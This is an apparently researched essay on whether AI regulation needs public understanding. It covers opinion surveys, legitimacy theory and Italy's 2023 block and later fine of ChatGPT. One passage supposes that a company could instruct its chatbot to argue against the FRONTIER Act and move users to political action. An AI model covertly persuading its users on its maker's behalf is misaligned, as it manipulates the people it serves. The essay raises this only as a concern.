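Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when voters aren't paying attention. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about these technical rules, so legislators deferred to managers' expertise, journalists rarely challenged it, and managers mostly got the rules they wanted. But executive pay angered the public, so politicians could gain votes by defying business. Lobbying works best on subjects that few people follow, so company influence and low public attention are connected explanations of inaction.

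Quiet politics describes Washington's handling of frontier models before 2026 fairly well. Most voters had never heard of the computing thresholds or evaluation agreements that determined what companies had to do. It is less clear how well the description fits now.

Data centres are clearly no longer a matter of quiet politics. Candidates in both parties changed their positions as the election approached, and advertisements that mentioned AI data centres cost $311 million across 137 races, according to AdImpact data cited by Climate Power. Neighbours also turned up to vote against particular projects. AI in general has drawn more public attention too, although far fewer people named it among their most important issues (35%) than named health care.

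Frontier safety has probably only partly left quiet politics. Most people have heard of the danger, and the attack on Hugging Face received wide coverage. But very few could follow an argument about whether an external auditor should see unredacted records, or would notice if a committee removed that requirement. Companies can therefore negotiate the most important details with little public attention, even while AI is widely debated.

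Business doesn't always lose when the public is paying attention, either. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that large technology platforms draw unusual power from the millions of consumers who depend on them and may resist rules that threaten their convenience. AI companies might gain the same protection as more people use chatbots every day, but so far they have little of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users thought government had done too little to regulate the technology, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users might become less supportive of regulation if a rule took away a service they liked.

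Two kinds of evidence could show whether frontier safety becomes a noisy issue in 2027. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list to choose from. If a substantial share began to name AI, the issue would be much more salient than the Cygnal poll implies. Campaigners could also look for legislators who changed their votes after hearing from constituents, especially Republicans in safe seats, who have less to fear from Democrats but might face a primary challenger.

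The FRONTIER Act, if its sponsors reintroduce it, will be the most direct test of whether public opinion restrains AI companies. Its audits and the power to suspend a model would restrain them most. If a committee weakens those provisions and voters neither notice nor object, the provisions are still part of quiet politics, however many people tell pollsters they want AI under human control. If the companies fail to weaken them because legislators fear the public reaction, public opinion will have begun to restrain the companies.

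## Does regulation need public understanding to be legitimate?

Whether an AI rule needs public understanding to be legitimate depends on the rule and on the kind of legitimacy in question. Most voters want the government to regulate AI, but few could say what an outside auditor of a frontier model would check. Some people conclude that governments should wait to impose strict rules until the public understands them, because the rules would otherwise lack legitimacy.

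### What "legitimate" can mean

In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, Fallon (2005) complained that American constitutional lawyers often call things legitimate without saying in what sense, and he distinguished three. A rule is legally legitimate if a body with the power to make it followed the required procedure. It is sociologically legitimate if people regard it as rightful. It is morally (or normatively) legitimate if it deserves their acceptance, whether or not they give it. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), an essay on Fallon's later work, adds that calling a legal system morally legitimate implies endorsing it, while calling it sociologically legitimate does not.

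Legal validity, justification and public acceptance don't always occur together. If Congress banned the training of larger models next year, the ban could be valid law and justified by the danger, and most people might still resent it.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having had a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from the rule solving a problem they have. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", the process between the two, which depends on whether officials work openly, answer for their decisions and consult the people affected.

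Public understanding matters most for input, because people can hardly authorise something they know nothing about. It matters much less for output. A fire code, for example, protects tenants who have never read it. Fair procedure needs somebody outside government who can follow what officials do, but journalists, judges and independent experts can do much of that for everyone else. The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models has secret thresholds, so it would fail Schmidt's test however well the public understood AI.

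A rule can also be morally legitimate without everybody understanding it. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that officials must be able to justify the most basic uses of state power with reasons that free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. This requires the government to have such reasons and state them publicly, but it doesn't require every citizen to have studied them.

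### The argument for waiting until people understand

The argument is therefore mainly about sociological legitimacy. It goes roughly like this.

1. Strong rules on advanced AI would impose costs that people notice.
2. People accept such costs only if they see the reason for them.
3. Few people now see the reason.
4. A government can't introduce or keep a rule that people don't accept.
5. So governments can't act until public understanding grows.

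The fourth step is doubtful, and people who make this argument usually leave it unstated. A rule on frontier developers needs perhaps a dozen companies to cooperate, whereas a ban on smoking in pubs needs millions of smokers to cooperate. Audits can go ahead even if the public dislikes the requirement. Public resistance would matter mainly at the next election, or if people found ways to keep using a model that the government had withdrawn.

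The first step is true of only some rules. Customers would notice nothing if a company had to publish its safety plan. If an audit delayed a new model by a month, they would go without a product they had never used. People would be affected much more if officials withdrew a model they rely on at work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that losses weigh more heavily on people than gains of the same size, so users would probably resent losing a model much more than waiting for one. A long halt to frontier development could also reduce the value of people's pensions.

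A lack of public understanding might help explain why no country has halted frontier AI development, but it can't explain why the United States has no federal disclosure duty, because such a duty would place almost no burden on ordinary people.

### Rules that became popular afterwards

Stockholm's congestion charge is good evidence that people can accept a cost without first seeing the reason for it. The city began charging drivers to enter its centre in January 2006, as a seven-month trial. Only about a third of residents had supported the charge the previous autumn. Traffic across the boundary fell by roughly a fifth, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. By 2011 about 70% supported it, according to Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped evaluate the scheme.

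Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers before the ban and again some months after it began. Support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. The ban restricted these smokers directly, and they had known for decades that smoking was harmful.

Other cities asked their voters first. About three quarters or more voted against a congestion charge in Edinburgh in 2005 and in Greater Manchester in 2008. Neither scheme went ahead, so nobody could see whether opinion would have changed. But experience doesn't always win people over. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and 57% voted against it in a referendum the following year, though support was higher than before the charge began. Most of the municipalities around Stockholm that held their own votes also rejected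 the city's charge. Their residents paid it too, but had less to gain from quieter streets in the centre.

These cases are only a partial guide to AI. People in Stockholm could see emptier roads, and Irish drinkers could smell the difference, but people can't see a catastrophe that an AI rule has prevented. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairing the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, and when little broke on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been invented. They could easily respond to a successful AI rule in the same way.

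People can also change their minds because a rule turns out to be less of a burden than they feared. This could well happen with AI. If audits became compulsory and chatbots went on working as before, opponents would find it harder to frighten people about audits. Stockholm's approach would suit compulsory audits well, since its trial had an end date and people could vote on the charge after living with it.

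People accept many technical rules without knowing the reasons for them. Hardly anyone could explain the statistics behind the approval of a new drug or the tests an aircraft must pass. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought the authorities treated people fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. If the same is true of AI, people could accept a trusted regulator's rules as legitimate with much less public understanding than this argument requires.

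### Explaining the harm or explaining the policy

The best evidence that understanding matters comes from climate policy. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. It randomly divided respondents into four groups. One group saw a two- to three-minute video about the harm climate change would do in their own country, such as heatwaves and floods. Another saw a five-minute video about how three policies work: a ban on cars with combustion engines, a carbon tax whose revenue goes back to people in cash, and a green infrastructure programme. A third group saw both videos, and the fourth saw neither.

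| | Video on the harm | Video on the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the three policies | Barely rose; significant in very few countries | Rose clearly, most of all for the carbon tax |
| Willingness to sign a petition, donate or change one's own habits | Rose | Did not rise |

The video on policies raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, even though it mentioned drawbacks such as higher petrol prices. In the countries where support rose, it was on average 27% higher among people who saw the video than in the group that saw nothing.

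The survey answers suggest why. Beliefs about whether a policy would cut emissions and pollution accounted for 24% of the differences in support. The belief that one's own household would lose accounted for 15%, and the belief that poor people would lose for 8%. The policy video addressed these beliefs directly. Among people who saw it, 47% thought that those on low incomes would gain from the carbon tax with cash transfers, compared with 30% of those who saw no video. Knowledge about climate change predicted support only weakly. Most respondents were already worried about the climate, so more information about the harm gave them little help in choosing between policies.

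Public opinion on AI is similar in one respect, since most people already think the technology is dangerous and want more regulation. So campaigners might gain more by explaining what an auditor does than by warning about extinction. But the carbon tax video could tell people about money they would receive, and AI audits offer no such payment.

Respondents also answered shortly after watching, and none of them had to pay the tax. People who live with a policy may be harder to persuade. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research by Matto Mildenberger and others in Canada and Switzerland, which return carbon revenue to households. Most people there underestimated their rebate. Telling them the true amount had a very small effect on opinion in Switzerland and reduced support in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Once people associate a policy with one party, a clear explanation may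 mainly remind them which party they support.

### The deficit model and its critics

In disputes about science, people have long argued that public resistance comes from a lack of knowledge and that experts can overcome it by informing the public. Critics named this idea the deficit model. Supporters of new technologies used to rely on it most, because they expected people to welcome nuclear power or genetically modified crops once they understood them. Some people who worry about AI now expect that people who understand the technology will instead want strict rules for it.

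The sociologist Brian Wynne developed his criticism by studying sheep farmers in north-west England. Radioactive rain from the Chernobyl accident fell on their hills in 1986, and the government stopped them from selling their sheep. Officials expected the restriction to last three weeks, but on some farms it lasted until 2012. The scientists had based their forecast on a different kind of soil. They also ran experiments on penned sheep, although farmers had told them that hill sheep do badly in pens. The farmers' distrust was a reasonable response to experts who had been wrong and hadn't listened, so giving them more information about radioactivity would not have addressed its cause.

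Surveys suggest that knowledge has only a small effect on attitudes. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were only slightly more favourable to science. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that among 1,540 Americans, those with the best scientific knowledge and numerical skills were no more worried about climate change than others. They were more divided over it, because people with different political values used their skills to defend opposite conclusions.

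Knowledge of AI and support for regulating it seem to go together. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the US and China, in December 2025. People who knew more about AI, and those who considered it riskier, were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference, perhaps because AI had not yet become a partisan issue as climate change has. It is unclear whether knowledge leads to support for regulation, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

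Support for regulation may depend more on politics when the question is more specific. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analysed a 2023 German survey, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. Using AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried about it. In an experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024), British adults felt no more at risk after using generative AI, and they liked the technology better.

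### Experiments on AI risk

Researchers have begun to test how learning about the risks of AI affects people. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. They told three of the groups that experts expected AI to replace human workers in many professions, by 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group, and gave the control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three informed groups taken together became more concerned about unemployment, but their views on limiting automation, retraining workers or paying a universal basic income did not change. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because respondents found it more credible.

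Similarly, the video on climate harm made people more worried but barely changed their views on policy. Neither experiment measured views on safety rules for frontier models, though, and people may see a closer connection between a dangerous model and a safety test than between automation and a basic income.

Making a risk feel closer also has uneven effects on policy attitudes. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes software with which people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In two experiments, one on science funding and one on protecting satellites from hackers, writing a story made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount. But compared with reading an expert's text on the same subject, it moved policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. A campaign that makes losing control of AI feel personal could therefore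 change opinion on regulation a lot or hardly at all.

Some AI safety campaigners hope that people who hear the full argument about extinction will be convinced. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard event on a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

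This is weak evidence for the hope. The audience had chosen to attend and was already alarmed, and there was no control group. Nate Soares, who conducted the study with the moderator, was also the speaker and a co-author of the book. The survey asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, but 93% had agreed beforehand, and it didn't ask about any particular rule. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that leading with extinction is unlikely to work on the general public at all, because people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to think about dangers unconnected to their own lives.

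Information can also reduce support for rules. In a study of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) showed some participants positive messages about what AI could do for the environment. Those participants' support for regulation fell and their support for subsidies rose, though they were in one sense better informed about AI.

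Even a large change in stated opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 people about various causes. The conversations led more people to sign real petitions, but they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Members of Congress respond to voters who write letters and turn up, so studies that measure only attitudes could overstate or understate what a campaign achieves.

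### Whom Americans would trust with AI

If trust can replace some understanding, it matters whom people trust. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analysed a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025 in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

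"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% of respondents rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how people's other views predicted their choice. Each extra point in people's rating of the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%, and reduced the odds of choosing private firms. People more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms instead.

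Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents may have meant it literally, because they trusted nobody on the list. The phrase "manage and operate" makes the answers harder to interpret. Most people want the government to inspect aircraft, but they might not want it to run an airline. Someone who would welcome a federal AI regulator could therefore have chosen a different answer.

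Other surveys give different rankings. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in several ways at once. Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom supported SB 813, California's bill for private certifiers, so it has an interest in independent experts ranking first. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict rules, puts international scientific organisations and national regulators above the companies.

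Both advocacy groups' surveys found relatively high trust in scientists and independent experts, and Fathom's found low trust in elected officials. Even before ChatGPT, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that 82% of Americans wanted AI and robots carefully managed, but that the public had only low to moderate trust in the institutions that might manage them. People would be more likely to believe a regulator with visible scientific independence than one whose head the White House can dismiss after four days, as it did at the American testing centre.

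### Consent without mass expertise

A government can also build consent by asking a small group of people to learn about a problem on everyone's behalf. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time with experts and campaigners from different sides, and ask for recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country lift its near-total ban on abortion. Voters agreed the next year, by 66% to 34%. But they already knew what abortion was, so the assembly may have helped more by showing politicians that change was possible than by teaching anyone.

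Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, with 60 residents chosen by lot meeting over three weekends. Governments had already agreed on the content of the AI Act, so the panel couldn't test whether an assembly can settle a disputed rule. A government that ignores an assembly may end up less trusted than before. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them, and the members rated his government's response just over 3 out of 10.

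The people who agree to take part may also be unrepresentative of the public. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online discussions in which Americans helped write policies for AI systems, including one on medical advice. Of the participants, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a Pew survey. Support for the medical advice policy was 87% among excited participants and 54% among concerned ones. If the group had matched Pew's figures, overall support would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Random selection reduces this problem, but people can still decline the invitation.

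Britain used a committee of experts and laypeople to regulate research on human embryos. After the first birth from in-vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the government appointed an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 it recommended letting licensed scientists study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to go further. Around the fifteenth day an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of a body plan, and after that it can no longer split into twins. Three of the 16 members opposed all embryo research. Warnock thought society needed a definite limit, and later pointed out that anyone can count to 14, but she didn't claim that science had shown 14 to be the right number.

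Most British people didn't know what a primitive streak was, but they could understand a 14-day limit on embryo research and trust that somebody would enforce it. Parliament passed the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

The Warnock rule was easier to accept than a strict AI rule would be. No laboratory could keep an embryo alive for 14 days until about 2016, so for decades the limit prevented almost nothing that scientists could do. The 14-day limit was also precise and kept its meaning. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is equally precise, but hardly anyone can picture it, and better algorithms will make it outdated. A better equivalent might be a rule about conduct, such as one that bars companies from running a model they can't shut down. People could understand that at once, though engineers would still have to decide how to test compliance.

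### When informing becomes persuading

Warnock's report alone did not persuade Parliament. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients spent the next five years campaigning for the research. They often called an embryo in its first 14 days a "pre-embryo", a term their opponents thought made the research sound harmless. When MPs voted again in 1990, they supported research by 364 to 193. The campaigners had given legislators accurate information about infertility and inherited disease, but had also chosen words that favoured their own side.

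AI safety campaigns can do the same. The research firm Engagious showed messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned dials to register their reactions moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "compelling narrative" for safety guardrails that works with men and women on both sides. The narrative starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turns to future catastrophes. These are all real concerns, but their order is based on what moves audiences. Someone who comes to support safety tests because they dislike a local data centre may not understand the tests any better.

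Companies have more money and a more direct route to the public. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent over $200 million on a successful campaign for a Californian ballot measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees, and sent messages about it to people who opened their apps. Millions of people now use chatbots to look things up, so many voters may learn about the FRONTIER Act from a chatbot made by a company the Act would restrict. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a company which instructed its chatbot to argue against a bill could move some users to act. People can want a rule that would expose this without suspecting any company of doing it now.

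A campaign looks more like information if it tells people the policy's downsides, and if they could hear all of it and still reasonably say no. The climate policy video does fairly well on this test, because it told viewers that electric cars can cost more and have a shorter range. An equally honest campaign for halting frontier AI would mention delayed medicines and lost investment, and one for leaving the companies alone would mention that many of their own researchers fear a catastrophe.

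That second account matters because inaction also imposes something on people without their informed consent. If few people understand AI well enough to authorise strict rules, just as few can authorise companies to build superintelligence, so a demand for public understanding can't count only against regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, of the major powers' approaches, the American emphasis on innovation and the market fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans.

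### What people would need to understand

The amount of understanding a rule needs depends mostly on how much of its cost people would feel.

| Rule | What people would notice | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Almost nothing | That the duty exists |
| Outside audits | Perhaps later releases or slightly higher prices | Who the auditors are, and who pays them |
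| Suspension of a model in use | A tool they rely on stops working | Why officials stopped this model, how long for, and how to challenge the decision |
| A long halt to frontier development | Smaller pensions, some lost jobs, slower progress in medicine | Why the danger justifies these losses, and what would stop other countries from carrying on |

Nobody in this table needs to know how a neural network learns. For audits, people mainly need reasons to trust the auditor. The claim that governments need public understanding is much more convincing for a halt, because the losses would be large and last for years, and no expert can decide for everyone else how much risk is worth accepting. A government that imposed a halt without persuading the public would probably lose the next election, and its successor could restart development.

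Suspensions are the hardest case in practice because officials would have to act within days, too quickly to explain a new danger to the public. Critics disputed the legitimacy of the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models partly for this reason. But a government can explain the procedure beforehand, including what evidence officials need, who checks it, and when the suspension ends. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first suspension would last 45 days, a limit that is easy for the public to understand.

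## Short blocks by national regulators: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Several governments have stopped an AI service at a few days' notice, without first explaining the danger to the public or passing a new law. Italy did this to ChatGPT in 2023 and to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and three Asian countries did it to xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. These are temporary national restrictions, orders by one state's authorities that stop or limit an AI service for a time, usually until the company meets stated conditions. Five features describe such an order:

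- who orders it, such as a privacy regulator or a minister;
- the law that gives them the power;
- the event or discovery that triggered it;
- what it stops, which may be the whole service, new downloads or a single function;
- what ends it, such as a date, a court ruling or changes to the product.

A company cannot end a permanent ban by improving its product. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A ban on officials' devices restricts only government staff. Sweden adopted one in October 2026, and Australia adopted one for DeepSeek in February 2025. A company may also choose to withhold a product, as Anthropic did when it kept its Mythos model from the public.

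A government ban is easy to confuse with a company not offering its service in a country. Economists who studied the Italian block wrote that China, Russia and North Korea had already banned ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not offer the service in any of those countries.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of paying subscribers' cards. The fault affected at most 440 Italians. Press reports of the fault led the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to open an inquiry, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The full board ratified the order on 8 April.

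The order covered much more than the fault. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision that fined OpenAI, lists four grounds. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. OpenAI also said the service was for people over 13 but did nothing to check their age. All four problems had existed since the launch in November 2022 and had little to do with the fault, so the fault worked as a focusing event.

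The Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority immediately limit a company's use of personal data. Legally, the order covered the data of people in Italy, not the chatbot itself. But ChatGPT can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI closed the service to Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

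Negotiations were quick. OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April and sent proposals over the next two days. On 11 April the Garante published nine conditions and said it would suspend the block once OpenAI met the first seven. The table groups the conditions from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and adds OpenAI's responses from the later decision.

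| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and linked to it on the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest", which allows some uses of data without consent |
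| Let people object to the use of their data | 30 April | Put forms online |
| Correct false information about people, or delete the data if correction was impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm they were old enough |
| Verify ages properly | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
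| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview, bought space in two papers, made a web page and planned a video |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the main deadline and four weeks after it went offline there. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, and ANSA (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that some of the new information was also available outside Europe. Italy's regulator, which is responsible for 59 million people, therefore brought about changes to the product for hundreds of millions.

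Most of the changes affected what OpenAI told people and what they could refuse. A child could still type in a false date of birth. OpenAI did not have to retrain its models, and it had no reliable way to correct a model that produced false statements about a person.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister at the time, called the block disproportionate and said that practically every online service had privacy problems. But the Garante is independent of the government, so it did not need his agreement, and only one company had to comply.

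### A regulator that ordered public education

The last condition is relevant to whether rules need public understanding. The Garante wanted Italians to learn from television, radio, newspapers and the internet that OpenAI had probably used their data, and how to have it deleted. The message had to reach people who had never used ChatGPT, because OpenAI had collected information about them from the web.

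The order required OpenAI to agree the content of its campaign with the Garante first, but OpenAI ran the campaign without doing so. The Garante objected on 18 May. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages, but the Garante thought these were unlikely to reach enough people. It later fined the company €15 million, including €5.68 million for failing to carry out the campaign as ordered. Only €320,000 was for the unreported data leak, and the remaining €9 million was for problems with transparency and the legal basis for training, and for the lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign, with content that it would approve in advance.

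OpenAI never had to run that campaign, because its appeal automatically suspended the requirement and a court then annulled it. The Garante had acted first and tried to inform the public afterwards, the reverse of what people recommend when they say governments must wait for public understanding. It got the product changed within a month. The block itself may have taught Italians more about the dispute than the campaign would have, since it made front-page news and affected every user who tried to log in.

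### The fine, and why a court annulled it

The Garante imposed the fine on 2 November 2024. The Rome court annulled it on 18 March 2026 because Italy was no longer the country entitled to punish OpenAI. The court did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

The GDPR divides cases between countries through its lead-authority rule, also called the one-stop shop.

1. If a company has no establishment in the EU, every national authority can act to protect people in its own country.
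2. Once the company has its main establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on any use of data that crosses borders. The other authorities can comment and object.
3. Another authority can still act alone if a case affects only its own country, if the matter is urgent, or if the lead authority declines the case.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised that subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks before that recognition, but did not impose the fine until almost nine months after it.

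Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company acquires a main establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations. It had therefore sent Ireland the complaint about false information and kept the violations it considered finished before February 2024.

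The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that distinction. The opinion says it concerns "mainly" continuing violations, and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the violation in detail just to determine which authority could investigate it. In her view, only the date of the final decision counts, and Ireland was in charge by then.

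This gives companies and regulators a clear rule, but it may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for what it did at the launch. In *Establish, Then Escape*, legal scholars doubt that Ireland can penalise conduct that ended before OpenAI had any recognised establishment there, and they want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the matter. But the law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), assumes that the Irish authority will take up the case.

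The ruling also gives a company under investigation a reason to open an EU office quickly. Suppose an authority spends two years on a case and the company's new establishment gains recognition a month before the decision. The authority must hand over its file, and the new lead authority may have to start again or may lack the power to continue. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that OpenAI incorporated its Irish company four days after the data leak. But that was six days before the block, so the block can't have caused it, and the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

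The annulment did not affect the 2023 block. The judge accepted that national authorities can still take provisional measures when they urgently need to protect people, even if another country leads. These measures can last at most three months. Italy could therefore probably still block a chatbot for a few weeks, but it would struggle to fine the company afterwards.

Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened inquiries in 2023, and a joint task force published preliminary views a year later. Only Italy has issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The paper nevertheless credits Italy's block with real changes to the product and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. The timing supports this, since OpenAI made most of them within the four weeks when it was losing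 Italian users.

### What the block cost

Economists treated the block as a natural experiment because it began suddenly in Italy and didn't apply in neighbouring countries. They compared the change in Italians' work with the change in similar people's work elsewhere over the same days. The difference estimates the block's effect, provided nothing else affected work in only one of the countries.

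Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a "release", a finished version of a program that other people can install. Their daily chance of publishing one fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 2.4% among users who listed an organisation. This early result was widely repeated as a halving of Italian programmers' output, but their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly. Nothing changed significantly for users who listed no organisation, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

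A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and separated programmers by experience. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though slightly less on routine tasks such as fixing faults. The less experienced programmers may have improved because they were no longer losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes. An experiment cited in the paper found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

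*Beyond Code* (2025) found the opposite effect again, an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity in the first week. These studies measured output in different ways over only a few days close to Easter, so they can't establish whether the block helped or hurt programmers overall, though they make a large and lasting loss unlikely.

People also found ways around the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose in Italy and fell back when ChatGPT returned. These workarounds make the block's effect harder to measure. If a third of the affected programmers used a VPN and lost nothing, a 12% loss among the others would appear as an average loss of 8%. Other tools also remained available, including GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology.

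Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed companies. Smaller and younger companies suffered most. Four weeks without a chatbot can't explain a gap that large. If a company is worth 20 years of its current profits and earns nothing for four weeks, it loses less than 0.4% of its value. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years, or something else may have hurt the same companies that month.

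If much of the harm from a block comes from fear about what will follow, a regulator can reduce it by publishing its conditions and deadlines early. The Garante published its own after 12 days.

All of this evidence comes from a time when few people depended on chatbots. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, about 3% of the population. The same block today would interrupt far more work and probably meet far more resistance.

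### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025, after it released a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected, where they stored it and how they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

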